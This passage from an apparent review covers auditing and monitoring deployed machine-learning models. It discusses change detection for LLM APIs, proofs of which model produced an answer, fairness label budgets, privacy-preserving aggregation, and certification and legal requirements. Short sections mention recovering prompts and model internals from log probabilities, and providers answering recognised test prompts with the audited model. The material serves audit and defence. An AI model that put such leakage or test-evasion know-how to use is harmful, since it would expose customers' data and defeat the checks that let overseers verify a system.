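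In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints run by nine companies. Each endpoint was a service offering one of four Llama models. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the researchers could run trusted copies for comparison. They counted an endpoint as different only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version, and 11 of the 31 did. Some differed from Meta's version as much as a different language model would. All endpoints from Together AI passed, and the paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of its three authors, co-founded that company.

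If a provider's version differs from Meta's, an assessment of Meta's version doesn't automatically apply to it. The provider's version isn't necessarily worse, though. On a programming test, the size of the difference was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy.

Each audit cost less than a dollar, so a customer could afford one every day. But each allowed a 1% chance of a false alarm, so daily use would require a sequential test or a second check after every alarm.

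*DiFR* (2025) describes a later alternative, the Rank-based Uniformity Test. It takes one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a trusted copy, then checks whether the service's answers rank among the copy's as chance would predict. The test requires the trusted copy's internal probabilities, so a customer can't use it for a model whose weights are secret. The customer can instead compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones.

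### Detecting silent changes

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues made such comparisons cheap enough to run every hour (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). Some services return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely next tokens. The researchers sent the letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded these numbers. Their test statistic is the absolute change in each token's mean log probability, averaged across tokens. If three tokens averaged −0.7, −1.3 and −2.0 on one day and −1.1, −1.1 and −2.6 on the next, the statistic is (0.4 + 0.2 + 0.6)/3, or 0.4.

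The numbers also fluctuate when the model stays the same, partly because other customers' requests affect the calculation. The researchers therefore reported a change only if the statistic exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the endpoints. Because they compared successive 24-hour periods, a large change would show up within about a day. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year.

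Nobody confirmed the 37 changes. Two of the providers the researchers contacted did not reply, and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. Most changes affected models with public weights, but most monitored endpoints served such models. The method reacts to new hardware or software as well as to a new model, so an alarm is only a reason to repeat the fairness or privacy tests.

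Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they therefore developed a method that needs only the answers. It looks for "border inputs", which are prompts for which the two likeliest first tokens have almost equal probabilities. With the randomness setting at its minimum, the model should always choose the likeliest token, but when two are nearly tied, tiny rounding differences make it switch between them. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie, after which the same token appears every time.

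Researchers sent five prompts three times each, once a day for 23 days, to 53 endpoints and found lasting changes on eight. They counted a change as lasting only if it persisted for at least four days, though the method could detect changes sooner. For one of the eight, the provider confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests to an entirely different model. If two tokens are equally likely, three answers to one prompt agree by chance a quarter of the time, but the chance of this happening on all five prompts is only about one in 1,000. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year.

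Partial faults are harder to find. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded answers from its Claude models for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model. If they had affected the same share of the 15 daily test requests, only two or three answers would have come from a faulty server, which might have been too few to trigger an alarm. A company can compare its own servers with one another, which customers can't do.

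Some changes are documented but still easy to miss. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, report that DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for its service through ten documented releases in 19 months. A bank that tested the model in the first month and never read the release notes would have had no notice that it was later using a different one.

Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documents and interfaces of nine companies that offer their own models. Seven published numerical results of safety tests, but none let outsiders verify that the model in service was the one tested. Six had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or could be read as restricting it. One researcher did the scoring and the other checked the evidence, so individual scores may be debatable. The study measured what the companies disclosed, not how often their models changed.

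Testing a company's programming interface may reveal nothing about its chatbot. Three times in 2025, the Grok chatbot on the social network X ran with altered instructions. The company blamed employees for two incidents and a faulty update for the third. None of the seven providers with both a chatbot and a programming interface disclosed exactly which version its chatbot was using, so a customer who monitored only the programming interface might have missed the changes.

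### Leaks through a live interface

Attackers can also exploit the log probabilities that auditors use. Chauvin and colleagues note in their study of log probabilities that researchers have used them to recover the text of a prompt from a model's output. If a bank's prompt contains a customer's income and debts, those details may be at risk even if the visible answer omits them. Other researchers used log probabilities to work out confidential details of a language model, including the size of its internal layers, which harms the company rather than the people in its data.

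A change detector would not have caught either kind of leak, because the model stays the same. Query limits might slow an attack that needs many requests, but they would not stop someone from recovering a prompt from a single output. The provider can prevent these leaks by withholding log probabilities, but auditors then have to use border inputs or another method that needs only the answers.

### Proving which model gave an answer

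Statistical tests can miss small changes, and a provider could recognise the test prompts and answer them with the original model. The hosting company Replicate gives each model version a content hash, a code calculated from the version's files, which changes if the files change. Abraham and Bucknall consider this the strongest form of identification they found. But the customer still has to trust that the company runs the version whose hash it displays.

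A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for this trust. When a laboratory certifies a model, the provider publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each answer, the provider sends a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the customer's input. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights, and a provider that used other weights would have practically no chance of producing a valid proof. The proof covers only the committed calculation, so it won't reveal a filter that changes the answer afterwards unless the commitment includes that filter.

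Proving that a model produced an answer takes far longer than producing the answer. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. A 2024 system, zkLLM, needs several minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters, according to Chauvin and colleagues' study of log probabilities. Another method, TOPLOC, avoids much of this work by checking a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. All three methods require the provider's cooperation.

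A customer could reduce the work by demanding proofs for only a random sample of past answers. If a provider had used a different model for 10% of its answers, a random sample of 50 would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one of those answers. The provider would have to record every input and answer before learning which ones the customer will check.

A bank's scoring model involves far less arithmetic than a language model, so its proofs should be much faster. But every proof in June would have been valid, because the bank was still using its January model.

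## What practitioners report, and what monitoring costs

The cases from Amsterdam and the language-model services show what a check during operation can find, but not how many organisations carry one out. Literature reviews and surveys of engineers partly answer that question, but they include much less information about costs, most of which have to be estimated from assumptions.

### What published monitors check

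In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Naveed, Barnett and colleagues reviewed websites, tool documentation and preprints as well as peer-reviewed papers, an approach called a "multivocal" review. Their search returned 9,147 results. They filtered these, followed references and citations to find more, and kept 136 sources, 100 of them peer-reviewed. They left out language models to limit the scope.

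Detecting a loss of model performance was a stated goal in 45 of the review's sources, ensuring fairness in eight and ensuring privacy in three. Some sources describe a check without making it their goal, so the review's lists of techniques include more sources: more than 70 for drift in the input data, more than 50 for performance, 16 for fairness, 15 for explanations and three for privacy. The real imbalance may be larger, because the reviewers excluded papers that only present a new drift detector, or smaller, because a search for "monitoring" can miss work on fairness described as auditing.

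The reviewers classed 18 sources as research in industry, such as a trial on a real project or a survey of engineers. These include only two of the 15 sources on explanations, and none of the 16 on fairness or the three on privacy.

A later review by largely the same team, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, covers 94 sources on systems in use, including language models. Of the 78 that present an approach or a tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report one offline or under controlled conditions, and nine report one in live operation. Most of the 45 are vendors' websites. Seventeen sources offer some help with fairness, safety and similar concerns, while only four report gaps in this area as a problem. The reviewers suspect that the low number of reported gaps reflects a narrow scope rather than mature methods, which seems right, since engineers who don't measure fairness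 are unlikely to report difficulty measuring it.

### What engineers say

Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers, who described keeping models in service as repetitive, manual teamwork. They struggled to track data quality, investigate alerts, fix faults in complicated chains of models, and find the causes of rare errors. Zimelewicz and colleagues later surveyed 188 practitioners and found that most models in service had no monitoring.

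*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) summarises both studies and adds a survey of 91 practitioners in 11 countries, 77% of whom said that they monitor their systems. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier survey, which counted models. This one counted people, so someone who monitors one model out of ten counts as monitoring. The researchers also recruited 63 of the 91 through social media and direct messages, and people who care about monitoring are probably more likely to answer. More than three quarters of the respondents live in Pakistan, Australia or the United States, and two thirds work in teams of ten or fewer.

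About 75% of respondents who monitor their models had met problems in operation, compared with about half of those who don't. Either monitoring reveals problems or people start monitoring after a bad experience, and the survey results don't show which. Fairness violations made up 8% of the problems respondents described, against 38% for poor model performance, but they may be undercounted because respondents can't report an approval gap they have never measured.

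Self-reports are more useful for finding out what takes up people's time. Only about 31 of the 91 respondents answered the question about difficulties. Extra work and expense, including false alarms, storage and labelling, accounted for 40% of the points they raised. Setting up the monitors accounted for 31%, and connecting them to existing systems for 21%. Data problems made up just 8%, though one respondent said a lack of balanced labels made it hard to ensure fairness across subgroups. When asked how tools should improve, respondents gave 13% of their choices to monitoring fairness and 9% to monitoring privacy.

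The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also collected practitioners' views for its report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which focuses on generative AI. The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants complained of missing standards, a shortage of qualified staff and a lack of reliable labels. One said that months can pass before an organisation approves a field study, even one exempt from the rules on research with human subjects. Rao and colleagues grouped such remarks by topic, but the number of remarks depends on who attended and what the moderators asked. The report is good evidence that these obstacles exist, but it doesn't show how common they are.

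Both the interviews and the 2026 review suggest that finding a problem is often easier than dealing with it. In that review, 31 sources report difficulty tracing a fault to its cause, and 30 report missing skills or unclear responsibilities. Fifteen report missing labels, and 15 report poor alerts.

### Computing

A fairness monitor's calculations take very little computing time. The slowest average in Henzinger and colleagues' simulations with fully visible states was 54 microseconds per update, so a million decisions a day would take 54 seconds. Storing the execution traces is probably a larger burden, and respondents to the survey by Naveed and colleagues specifically mentioned the volume of logs.

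Other checks require far more computing. The likelihood ratio attack, for example, requires the bank to train many reference models. To check a language model's answers, operators often have a second language model grade them, so each check can take about as much computing as producing the answer. Operators can reduce the computing needed by grading only a sample or using a smaller grader. Rao and colleagues report that some organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost, but they don't give amounts.

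### Staff time for alarms and repairs

Suppose the bank runs 20 checks a week, for example on approval gaps in different regions and for different types of loan, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The bank will get 20 × 0.05 = 1 false alarm a week on average. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in a week is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If they share data, the average is still one a week, but several false alarms tend to occur together.

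If each false alarm takes a working day to clear up, the bank spends 52 working days a year on them. If real faults occur twice a year and the checks catch both, only two of 54 alarms are real. Staff will soon learn to ignore the alarms, which is the "alert fatigue" that several survey respondents described.

The bank could lower each check's false-alarm rate to 0.25%, which would mean one false alarm every 20 weeks. By Hoeffding's formula, it would then need 1.8 times as many decisions for the same precision. Sequential tests are better for a bank that wants to keep checking the same models. Each test has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over its whole lifetime, so 20 tests produce at most one on average, as long as the models stay within the limits.

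In the survey, 16% of respondents said that finding and fixing a problem takes less than a day, 44% said one or two days, and about 40% said three days or more. A lender that handles 1,000 applications a day would make 3,000 more decisions in the three days before a fix. The survey answers cover all kinds of faults, many of them slow responses or overloaded servers, and an unfair model may well take longer to fix.

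The bank may also have to reopen past decisions. Of 1,000 applicants from group B in June, the model refused 620. Reviewing these refusals at 15 minutes each would take 155 staff hours. Any compensation would be an additional cost.

### A budget for labels

To measure the equal-opportunity gap to within five points at a single look, the bank needs about 3,500 deserving applicants per group by Hoeffding's interval. Suppose the smaller group makes up 5% of applicants, and a fifth of its members deserve a loan. Nobody knows in advance which fifth, so the bank needs

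$$\frac{3{,}500}{0.2} = 17{,}500 \text{ labels from that group, drawn from } \frac{17{,}500}{0.05} = 350{,}000 \text{ decisions}$$

At 1,000 decisions a day, this takes almost a year, and by then the most recent borrowers will have barely begun to repay. If a fifth of the larger group is deserving too, the bank needs another 17,500 labels for that group, but it can draw these at random from the other 332,500 applicants.

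The amount of data needed depends heavily on the statistical method. The tighter version of Hoeffding's bound needs about 1,500 deserving applicants per group, which reduces the requirement for the smaller group to 7,500 labels and 150,000 decisions. An interval that stays valid however often the bank checks the results needs 16,600 deserving applicants per group. For the smaller group, that requires 83,000 labels and 1.66 million decisions, which would take about four and a half years.

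Borrowers eventually provide their own labels by repaying or defaulting. In other fields, someone has to judge each case. If a judgement takes ten minutes, 17,500 labels take about 2,900 hours, well over a year's work for one person. Welfare investigations like Amsterdam's take much longer than ten minutes.

Eight sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* suggest ways to handle missing or late labels, mainly by using stand-in measures. The reviewers recommend comparing these measures with real outcomes as they arrive, for a sample that includes cases where the monitor raised no alarm. Otherwise the organisation would not learn which problems the monitor had missed.

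### Loans that the bank never granted

The label budget assumes that the bank can get a label for any applicant, but a refused applicant has no loan to repay, and more data won't solve this problem. If the bank calculates equal opportunity only from people who repaid their loans, it will find an approval rate of 100% in both groups, because it approved all of them.

In June, 400 of 1,000 applicants from group B would repay a loan. The model approves 320 of them, along with 60 applicants who will default. The bank will eventually see how these 380 loans turn out, but it will never know how many of the 620 refused applicants would have repaid. If none would have, the true-positive rate is 100%. If all would have, it is 320/940, or 34%. The true rate is 80%, but the bank can only tell that it is between 34% and 100%. Even a million more applicants under the same policy would not narrow that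 range.

The bank could narrow the range by lending to a random sample of those it would normally refuse. With 100 such loans, about 13 borrowers would repay and 87 would default. By the usual approximation, this would narrow the range for the true-positive rate to roughly 73% to 89%. The defaults would be expensive for the bank and might also harm the borrowers. Alternatively, the bank could assume that refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones with similar records. That assumption is risky because the bank may have approved very few people with such records.

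A related problem arises in medicine when a model flags a patient as high-risk and the patient recovers because of the extra treatment, which makes the warning look like an error. Naveed and colleagues mention this in their review as a limitation that no monitor can easily avoid.

### Fairness needs data that privacy rules restrict

A bank that wants to find out whether it refuses people of one ethnic origin more often has to link applicants' ethnic origin to its decisions. Privacy rules restrict such records for good reason. Someone could use them to discriminate, and a thief could steal them along with people's incomes and debts. But if the bank deletes the data on ethnic origin, it can no longer detect unequal treatment.

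Participants in the NIST workshops described a similar conflict. They wanted to know whether groups such as children or doctors were using a system, without recording who those people were. Removing names may not be enough, since times and other details in an incident report can still identify a user. In the 2026 review, ten sources report privacy as an obstacle to monitoring and six offer some help.

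The simplest approach is to ask applicants to state their group voluntarily. If 60% answer, the bank needs about 583,000 decisions to reach the 350,000 in the label budget. People who expect discrimination may also be less willing to answer, which could make the measured gap wrong however many applicants the bank has.

The bank can instead use a proxy, such as a name or postcode, to guess each applicant's group. Suppose group B makes up 500 of 10,000 applicants, and the bank correctly identifies 80% of them but also wrongly puts 5% of group A in group B. The group it labels B then contains 400 people from B and 475 from A. With June's approval rates, the bank would measure a gap of 6.2 percentage points instead of 14. If it knows the error rates of its guesses, it can correct the estimate, but doing so more than doubles the margin of error.

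This calculation assumes that the wrongly classified people have the same approval rate as the rest of their group. That may be false when the proxy is a postcode. The proxy counts some people from group A who live in poor areas as members of B, and if the bank also refuses many of them, the gap may look larger than it is. Guesses about group membership are also sensitive data, and wrong ones can harm people.

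The bank could give its decisions to a trusted third party that holds the group data, matches the records and returns only totals. The bank then never learns which group anyone belongs to, but matching can fail. Suppose it fails for 8% of approved applicants from group B and 15% of refused ones, perhaps because the refused applicants' addresses are less complete. Group B's measured approval rate rises from 38% to about 40%, and if all of group A's records match, the gap shrinks from 14 to 12 points. The third party also becomes an attractive target for thieves.

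**Private aggregation.** Exact totals can reveal individuals, as in the example of the newcomer's debt, so the bank can add random noise to each count to achieve differential privacy. A common type of noise has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{\varepsilon}$$

people, or about 1.4 at ε = 1. If the bank adds this noise to the numbers of approvals and refusals, a group's approval rate typically moves by about 0.1 points with 1,000 applicants and about 5 points with 20. The noise therefore matters mainly for small groups.

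Repeated reports can require much more noise. If a dashboard counts the same people in 52 weekly reports and the bank wants a total ε of 1, simply adding up the reports' ε values leaves only 1/52 for each. The noise grows to about 74 people per count, which moves the approval rate of 1,000 applicants by about 5 points. The bank avoids this extra noise if each report covers only that week's new applicants and nobody applies twice. At 1,000 applications a day, a group that makes up 5% has 350 applicants a week. Noise at ε = 1 then moves its approval rate by about 0.3 points, compared with 2.6 points from ordinary chance.

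Private aggregation can produce approval rates with very little loss of accuracy. But it protects only the published totals, and someone still has to hold the group data to calculate them.

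## What certification schemes and laws require after release

Engineers rarely report monitoring fairness or privacy. Certification schemes and laws can give organisations a reason to monitor them, because customers may ask for a certificate and governments can make checks compulsory. The texts of these schemes and laws show what organisations have to do, but they are not evidence that the required measures protect anyone.

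### The parts of a certificate

A useful certificate names a property, a target, the evidence and a period of validity. The bank's certificate from January might contain the following.

- Property: the approval rates of groups A and B differ by less than five points.
- Target: version 3 of the scoring model, with its current cutoff score, for personal loans.
- Evidence: the number of applicants and approvals in each group, with a margin of error.
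- Validity: 12 months, as long as the model stays the same and the share of good payers in each group stays within five points of its January value.

Anisetti and colleagues write the first three parts as ⟨p, ToC, E⟩, where p is the property, ToC is the "target of certification" and E is the procedure for collecting evidence. The target is easy to overlook. For example, independent auditors can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, but this standard concerns how the organisation manages its AI. The bank could therefore hold such a certificate in June while its model had a 14-point approval gap.

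The Milan group assesses the training data, the training process and the model separately, each with its own triple. An authority can then issue three certificates or merge the results by a fixed rule. In the group's malware example, the failed check of the training process helped explain why the detector missed the altered samples. That helps a developer repair the detector, but testing the model alone would have been enough to refuse the certificate.

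The group recommends including the test in the definition of a property. This makes a certificate precise, but people can easily think it proves more than the test showed. For example, the group describes an attack that uses a model's predictions to infer whether a record was in its training data. The attack fails if the application returns only the final label, and the group concludes that privacy is preserved. But other attacks need only the labels, so the certificate should state which attack failed instead of calling the model private.

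The scheme has no period of validity. Anisetti and colleagues write that certificates must follow a model as it changes, but leave the method to later work.

### Renewing, suspending and voiding a certificate

Suppose the bank regularly sends its counts to the auditor who issued the January certificate. In April the approval gap is one point, with 2,000 applicants per group. The 95% interval runs from about −2 to 4 points, which is within the limit, so the auditor renews the certificate.

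In early June, after the employer has closed, the gap is 14 points among the first 100 applicants per group. That sample is too small to show whether the model still meets the limit, so the auditor should suspend the certificate, which means that the bank can't use it as proof until more data arrive. By the end of the month there are 1,000 applicants per group, enough to show that the model has failed, and the auditor voids the certificate. (An auditor who looks this often should use a sequential test, which would need more applicants.)

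Retraining would void the certificate too, even if it closed the gap, because the certificate covered the old model. The auditor would have to test the new model but could reuse evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as a check of how the bank verifies incomes. A new layout for the application form would probably not affect the certificate.

A privacy certificate needs a different list of events. The employer's closure would not affect a guarantee of ε = 0.5, but retraining on the same borrowers' records would, because it adds to the total privacy loss.

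### The argument that change makes assessment obsolete

Some researchers doubt that a certificate for a changing system can stay meaningful for long. *Why it Remains Challenging to Assess Artificial Intelligence*, an early literature review by Brecker, Lins and Sunyaev, found that research on the subject was scattered across disciplines. *AI Impermanence*, by Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025), then developed the argument from 25 interviews with 14 technical experts, four assessors and eight academic researchers.

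They distinguish three kinds of change: accidental change, for instance when the world around the system changes; change through an update; and change by design, because the system keeps learning during operation. The bank's problem in June was accidental in this sense. Instacart, a grocery delivery service, had the same kind of problem with a model that suggested replacements for out-of-stock products. In March 2020, when the pandemic changed people's shopping habits, the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61%. A certificate issued that February would have been out of date within weeks, even though nobody had changed the model.

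Brecker and colleagues therefore oppose fixed periods of validity. Certificates under EU data protection law, for example, can last three years, with yearly checks, if the system doesn't change substantially. That condition would not have helped Instacart. Brecker and colleagues recommend setting a separate period for each system, based on continuous monitoring of the system, its inputs and its surroundings.

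They also criticise the habit of treating a model that doesn't learn after release as the safer choice. Several interviewees said that organisations avoid retraining because they fear undesirable changes and can't afford to reassess the whole system each time. Such a model is easier to certify but may fit its users less well every year.

The argument is strong for fairness and accuracy, which depend on the people a model is used on. It is weaker for privacy, since a differential privacy guarantee still holds when the population changes. The recommendation is also partly circular, because if surveillance is good enough to determine how long a certificate should last, a customer might as well read the surveillance results. A fixed end date is still useful as a backstop, because a monitor may fail without anyone noticing.

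The interviews record experts' concerns but don't measure how often certificates have failed. They took place from August to November 2022, so complaints about expensive and immature monitoring tools may be out of date. Three members of the Milan group co-wrote the paper, so it isn't independent support for the group's work on certification.

### Certificates that change with the system

One reply to this argument is to narrow a certificate instead of voiding it. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) summarises such a proposal, made by Bakirtzis and colleagues in 2022 for autonomous systems. A "dynamic" certificate lists the permitted combinations of use and context, and testers revise the list as the system learns. In June the bank could remove the region around the closed employer from the list and have staff decide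 applications from there, while the certified model still decided the rest. However, staff can also be biased, as Amsterdam found with its caseworkers.

Anisetti and colleagues trace dynamic certification to a 2012 project on software that assembles itself from online services. Dynamic certification thus exists for ordinary software, whose parts behave predictably. The closest trial for machine learning is the Milan group's experiment with Connecticut detention records, but it tested switching between models, not certification.

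Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts about using explanations as evidence. The experts found explanation methods helpful for discovering faults during development but expected little benefit for certification, which relies on complete and correct information about a system.

Another response is to use an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about a system to its evidence. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes updating this argument as the system changes. During operation, monitors would track each claim's assumptions and confidence score. If the score fell below a limit such as 0.95, engineers would have to reopen the claim and supply new evidence. Each claim would also include an estimate of the resources needed to renew its evidence, to help engineers decide what to redo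 first.

They have built only the part that works before release, and the monitoring and updating phases are still proposals. In their example of an imagined robot that inspects a nuclear store, the software rewrites part of the argument whenever the results of one verification tool change. Engineers still have to link a second tool's results by hand.

In *From Trust-by-Design to Continuous Trust in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Fettke and Reisig (2026) propose letting outsiders compare a company's records with a formal model of how the company should work. In their example, a refund department must never let employees decide their own claims. An observer can detect a violation of this rule from a single case, whereas detecting a gap in approval rates takes more than one. Fettke and Reisig do not yet have a tool for making the comparison.

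### Evidence with an expiry date

A third reply, proposed by Srivastava (2026) in *R-BED*, is to put the time limit on the evidence. Each piece of evidence in a register would have a review date, a list of the system parts it depends on and, optionally, an expiry date. When a part changes, the effect depends on the size of the change and on how much the evidence relies on that part.

| How much the evidence relies on the part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
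|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Moderately | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. "Retest" means nobody may base a new decision on the evidence until someone has repeated the test. The bank's approval counts depend critically on the scoring model, so a minor change to the model would require new counts, and a major change would make the old counts invalid. An authorisation to use the system is valid only while the evidence behind it is valid.

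The bank would also have to set its limit before the test. A claim about a rate counts as supported only if the upper end of the confidence interval is within that limit. Suppose the bank claims that fewer than 1% of certain prompts make its letter-writing model reveal a customer's data. To support this at 95% confidence, it would need 299 independent trials with no leaks. To support a claim of fewer than 0.1%, it would need 2,995 such trials.

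This is the most concrete of the proposals, but it has two gaps. First, the rules don't account for the combined effect of patches, so fifty small ones could alter a model considerably without triggering a retest. Srivastava advises organisations to set their own limit for this. Second, the table covers only changes to parts of the system, and in June only the applicants changed. The register would have caught this only if the bank had listed such a change among the events that invalidate its evidence.

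Srivastava demonstrates the method on a fictional refund system and says nobody has validated it in practice. All the responses described here are therefore proposals, except dynamic certification of ordinary software and the part of the assurance case that works before release.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system, or have one developed, and put it into service under their own name, from deployers, who use it. A bank that builds and uses its own scoring model is both a provider and a deployer.

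The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In practice, monitoring should become compulsory on the same dates. The postponement doesn't mention the chapter that contains the duty to monitor, but that duty applies only to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus also postponed the rules that define them.

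Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime, and to use them to evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Providers need a written plan for this "post-market monitoring" as part of the technical documentation. The original Act required the European Commission to issue a binding template for the plan. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties begin. This gives providers more freedom to fit the plan to their organisation, but customers may find it harder to compare providers' plans.

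The Act sets no interval for these checks and no maximum approval gap. The bank's plan could track only accuracy and still formally comply, unless an authority objected that it ignored bias. Bodies that enforce equality law can request the documentation, including the plan, through the market surveillance authority.

A provider has to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is either a change to the system's intended purpose or a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider set out and assessed in advance don't count. For credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

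The employer's closure in June would not trigger a new assessment because it is not a modification. Only monitoring could reveal the problem. It is debatable whether a 14-point gap would break the AI Act, which requires providers to check their data for bias but doesn't define an acceptable difference in outcomes. Anti-discrimination law applies separately.

The new duties don't apply to a high-risk system that a provider puts into service before they start, unless its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by a final deadline. A bank could therefore launch its model in 2027, leave the design unchanged and avoid the monitoring duty for years. It is unclear whether ordinary retraining counts as a significant design change. If it does, the bank has a reason not to correct an unfair model, and Brecker and colleagues' interviewees already described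 organisations that avoid retraining.

### What deployers have to do

A bank that buys its model from a provider must monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If the bank has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. These duties take effect at the same time as the other high-risk duties, and the Omnibus didn't change what they require.

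Banks, however, meet the monitoring duty if they follow financial law's internal governance rules, which don't necessarily require them to measure approval gaps.

Deployers must also keep the system's logs for a period that suits its purpose, and at least six months. Six months of loan logs is enough to check demographic parity but not equal opportunity, because many loans default later than that. Banks must keep the logs with the records that financial law requires, and may well have to keep them longer. An employer or a welfare office that kept logs only for the minimum period could delete the records of its decisions before learning whether they were correct.

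### Sensitive data for detecting bias

The earlier version of the Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to providers of other AI systems. Lawmakers intended the new article to apply before the high-risk duties so that providers could prepare. Article 4a expressly does not require deployers, or providers of systems that aren't high-risk, to look for bias. Sex and age are not sensitive data in this legal sense, so a bank doesn't need the permission to compare women with men.

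The bank may use the sensitive data only if it shows that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must restrict access, use measures such as pseudonyms, and record why it needed the sensitive data. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

These conditions suit a single investigation better than permanent monitoring. After correcting the June gap, the bank would have to delete its records of the applicants' ethnic origins and could keep only totals. It could not later use the records to test a different definition of fairness, and it would have to justify collecting the data again to check whether the correction had lasted.

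The bank also must not give other parties access to the data. This seems to rule out sending applicants' ethnic origins to a trusted third party for matching. An outside auditor would probably have to send code for the bank to run, as Lighthouse did in Amsterdam, and rely on the totals the bank returned.

### Continuous auditing and changes approved in advance

The European standards organisation ETSI describes continuous auditing-based conformity assessment in its specification TS 104 008. An organisation first turns each requirement into a measure with a limit. Software then collects evidence from the system, such as logs and test results, calculates the measures and compares them with the limits. The result updates the system's conformity status, and the cycle repeats on schedule or after a change.

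This procedure closely resembles the bank's five-step assessment cycle, but it ends in a statement that a certifier or customer can rely on. The specification sets out the procedure and lets its users choose the limits, so the bank could allow an approval gap of five points or 20 and still follow the same audit steps. Following the specification also doesn't give providers a legal presumption that they comply with the AI Act, because it is not a harmonised standard.

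Normally, a manufacturer may need a new authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before significantly changing a medical device that the agency has already authorised. With a predetermined change control plan, the agency reviews planned changes in advance. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

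For a model that predicts deaths after surgery, a plan might allow yearly retraining if accuracy stays above a stated level for both women and men. The manufacturer can then release each retrained model that meets this condition without seeking approval again. The plan does not cover a model that fails the condition or one intended for a new purpose, such as predicting deaths after operations on children.

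The choice of tests matters because the updates to Davis and colleagues' pneumonia model could have passed under a plan that checked only overall calibration, even though they helped mainly men. The plan covers changes to the device, so if the patients change and the model stays the same, the manufacturer will notice only if it also monitors the model.

The AI Act's exemption for changes assessed in advance works similarly. But the FDA reviews the plan, while a bank in the EU would assess its own plan.

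### New York City's yearly bias audits

New York City has required yearly audits of some hiring software since 2023. Under Local Law 144, employers may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, as well as for combinations of these:

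$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If a tool selects 52% of one group and 38% of another, the second group's impact ratio is 0.73. US employment regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but New York City's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.73 and continue to use the tool.

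A yearly figure can also hide a recent change. Suppose the tool selects 52% of both groups from January to May, but from June onwards it selects 52% of the first group and only 38% of the second. With equal numbers of applicants every month, the second group's rate for the whole year is 43.8% and its impact ratio is 0.84. The audit would report a ratio above 0.8, although the ratio had been 0.73 for seven months.

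In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforces the law. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The sample is small and the potential cases are not proven violations, but the difference suggests that the department missed most of the problems it was looking for.

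### The requirements side by side

| Text | Property | How often | Who checks | Is a number set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, providers | Compliance with the high-risk requirements, including those on bias and accuracy | Throughout the system's lifetime, no fixed interval | The provider | No |
| EU AI Act, deployers | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | During use, according to the instructions | The deployer | No |
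| EU data protection certificates | Compliance with data protection law | Yearly checks, renewal after up to three years | A certification body or authority | No |
| ETSI TS 104 008 | Whatever the user specifies | On schedule or after a change | The organisation or an outside assessor | By the user |
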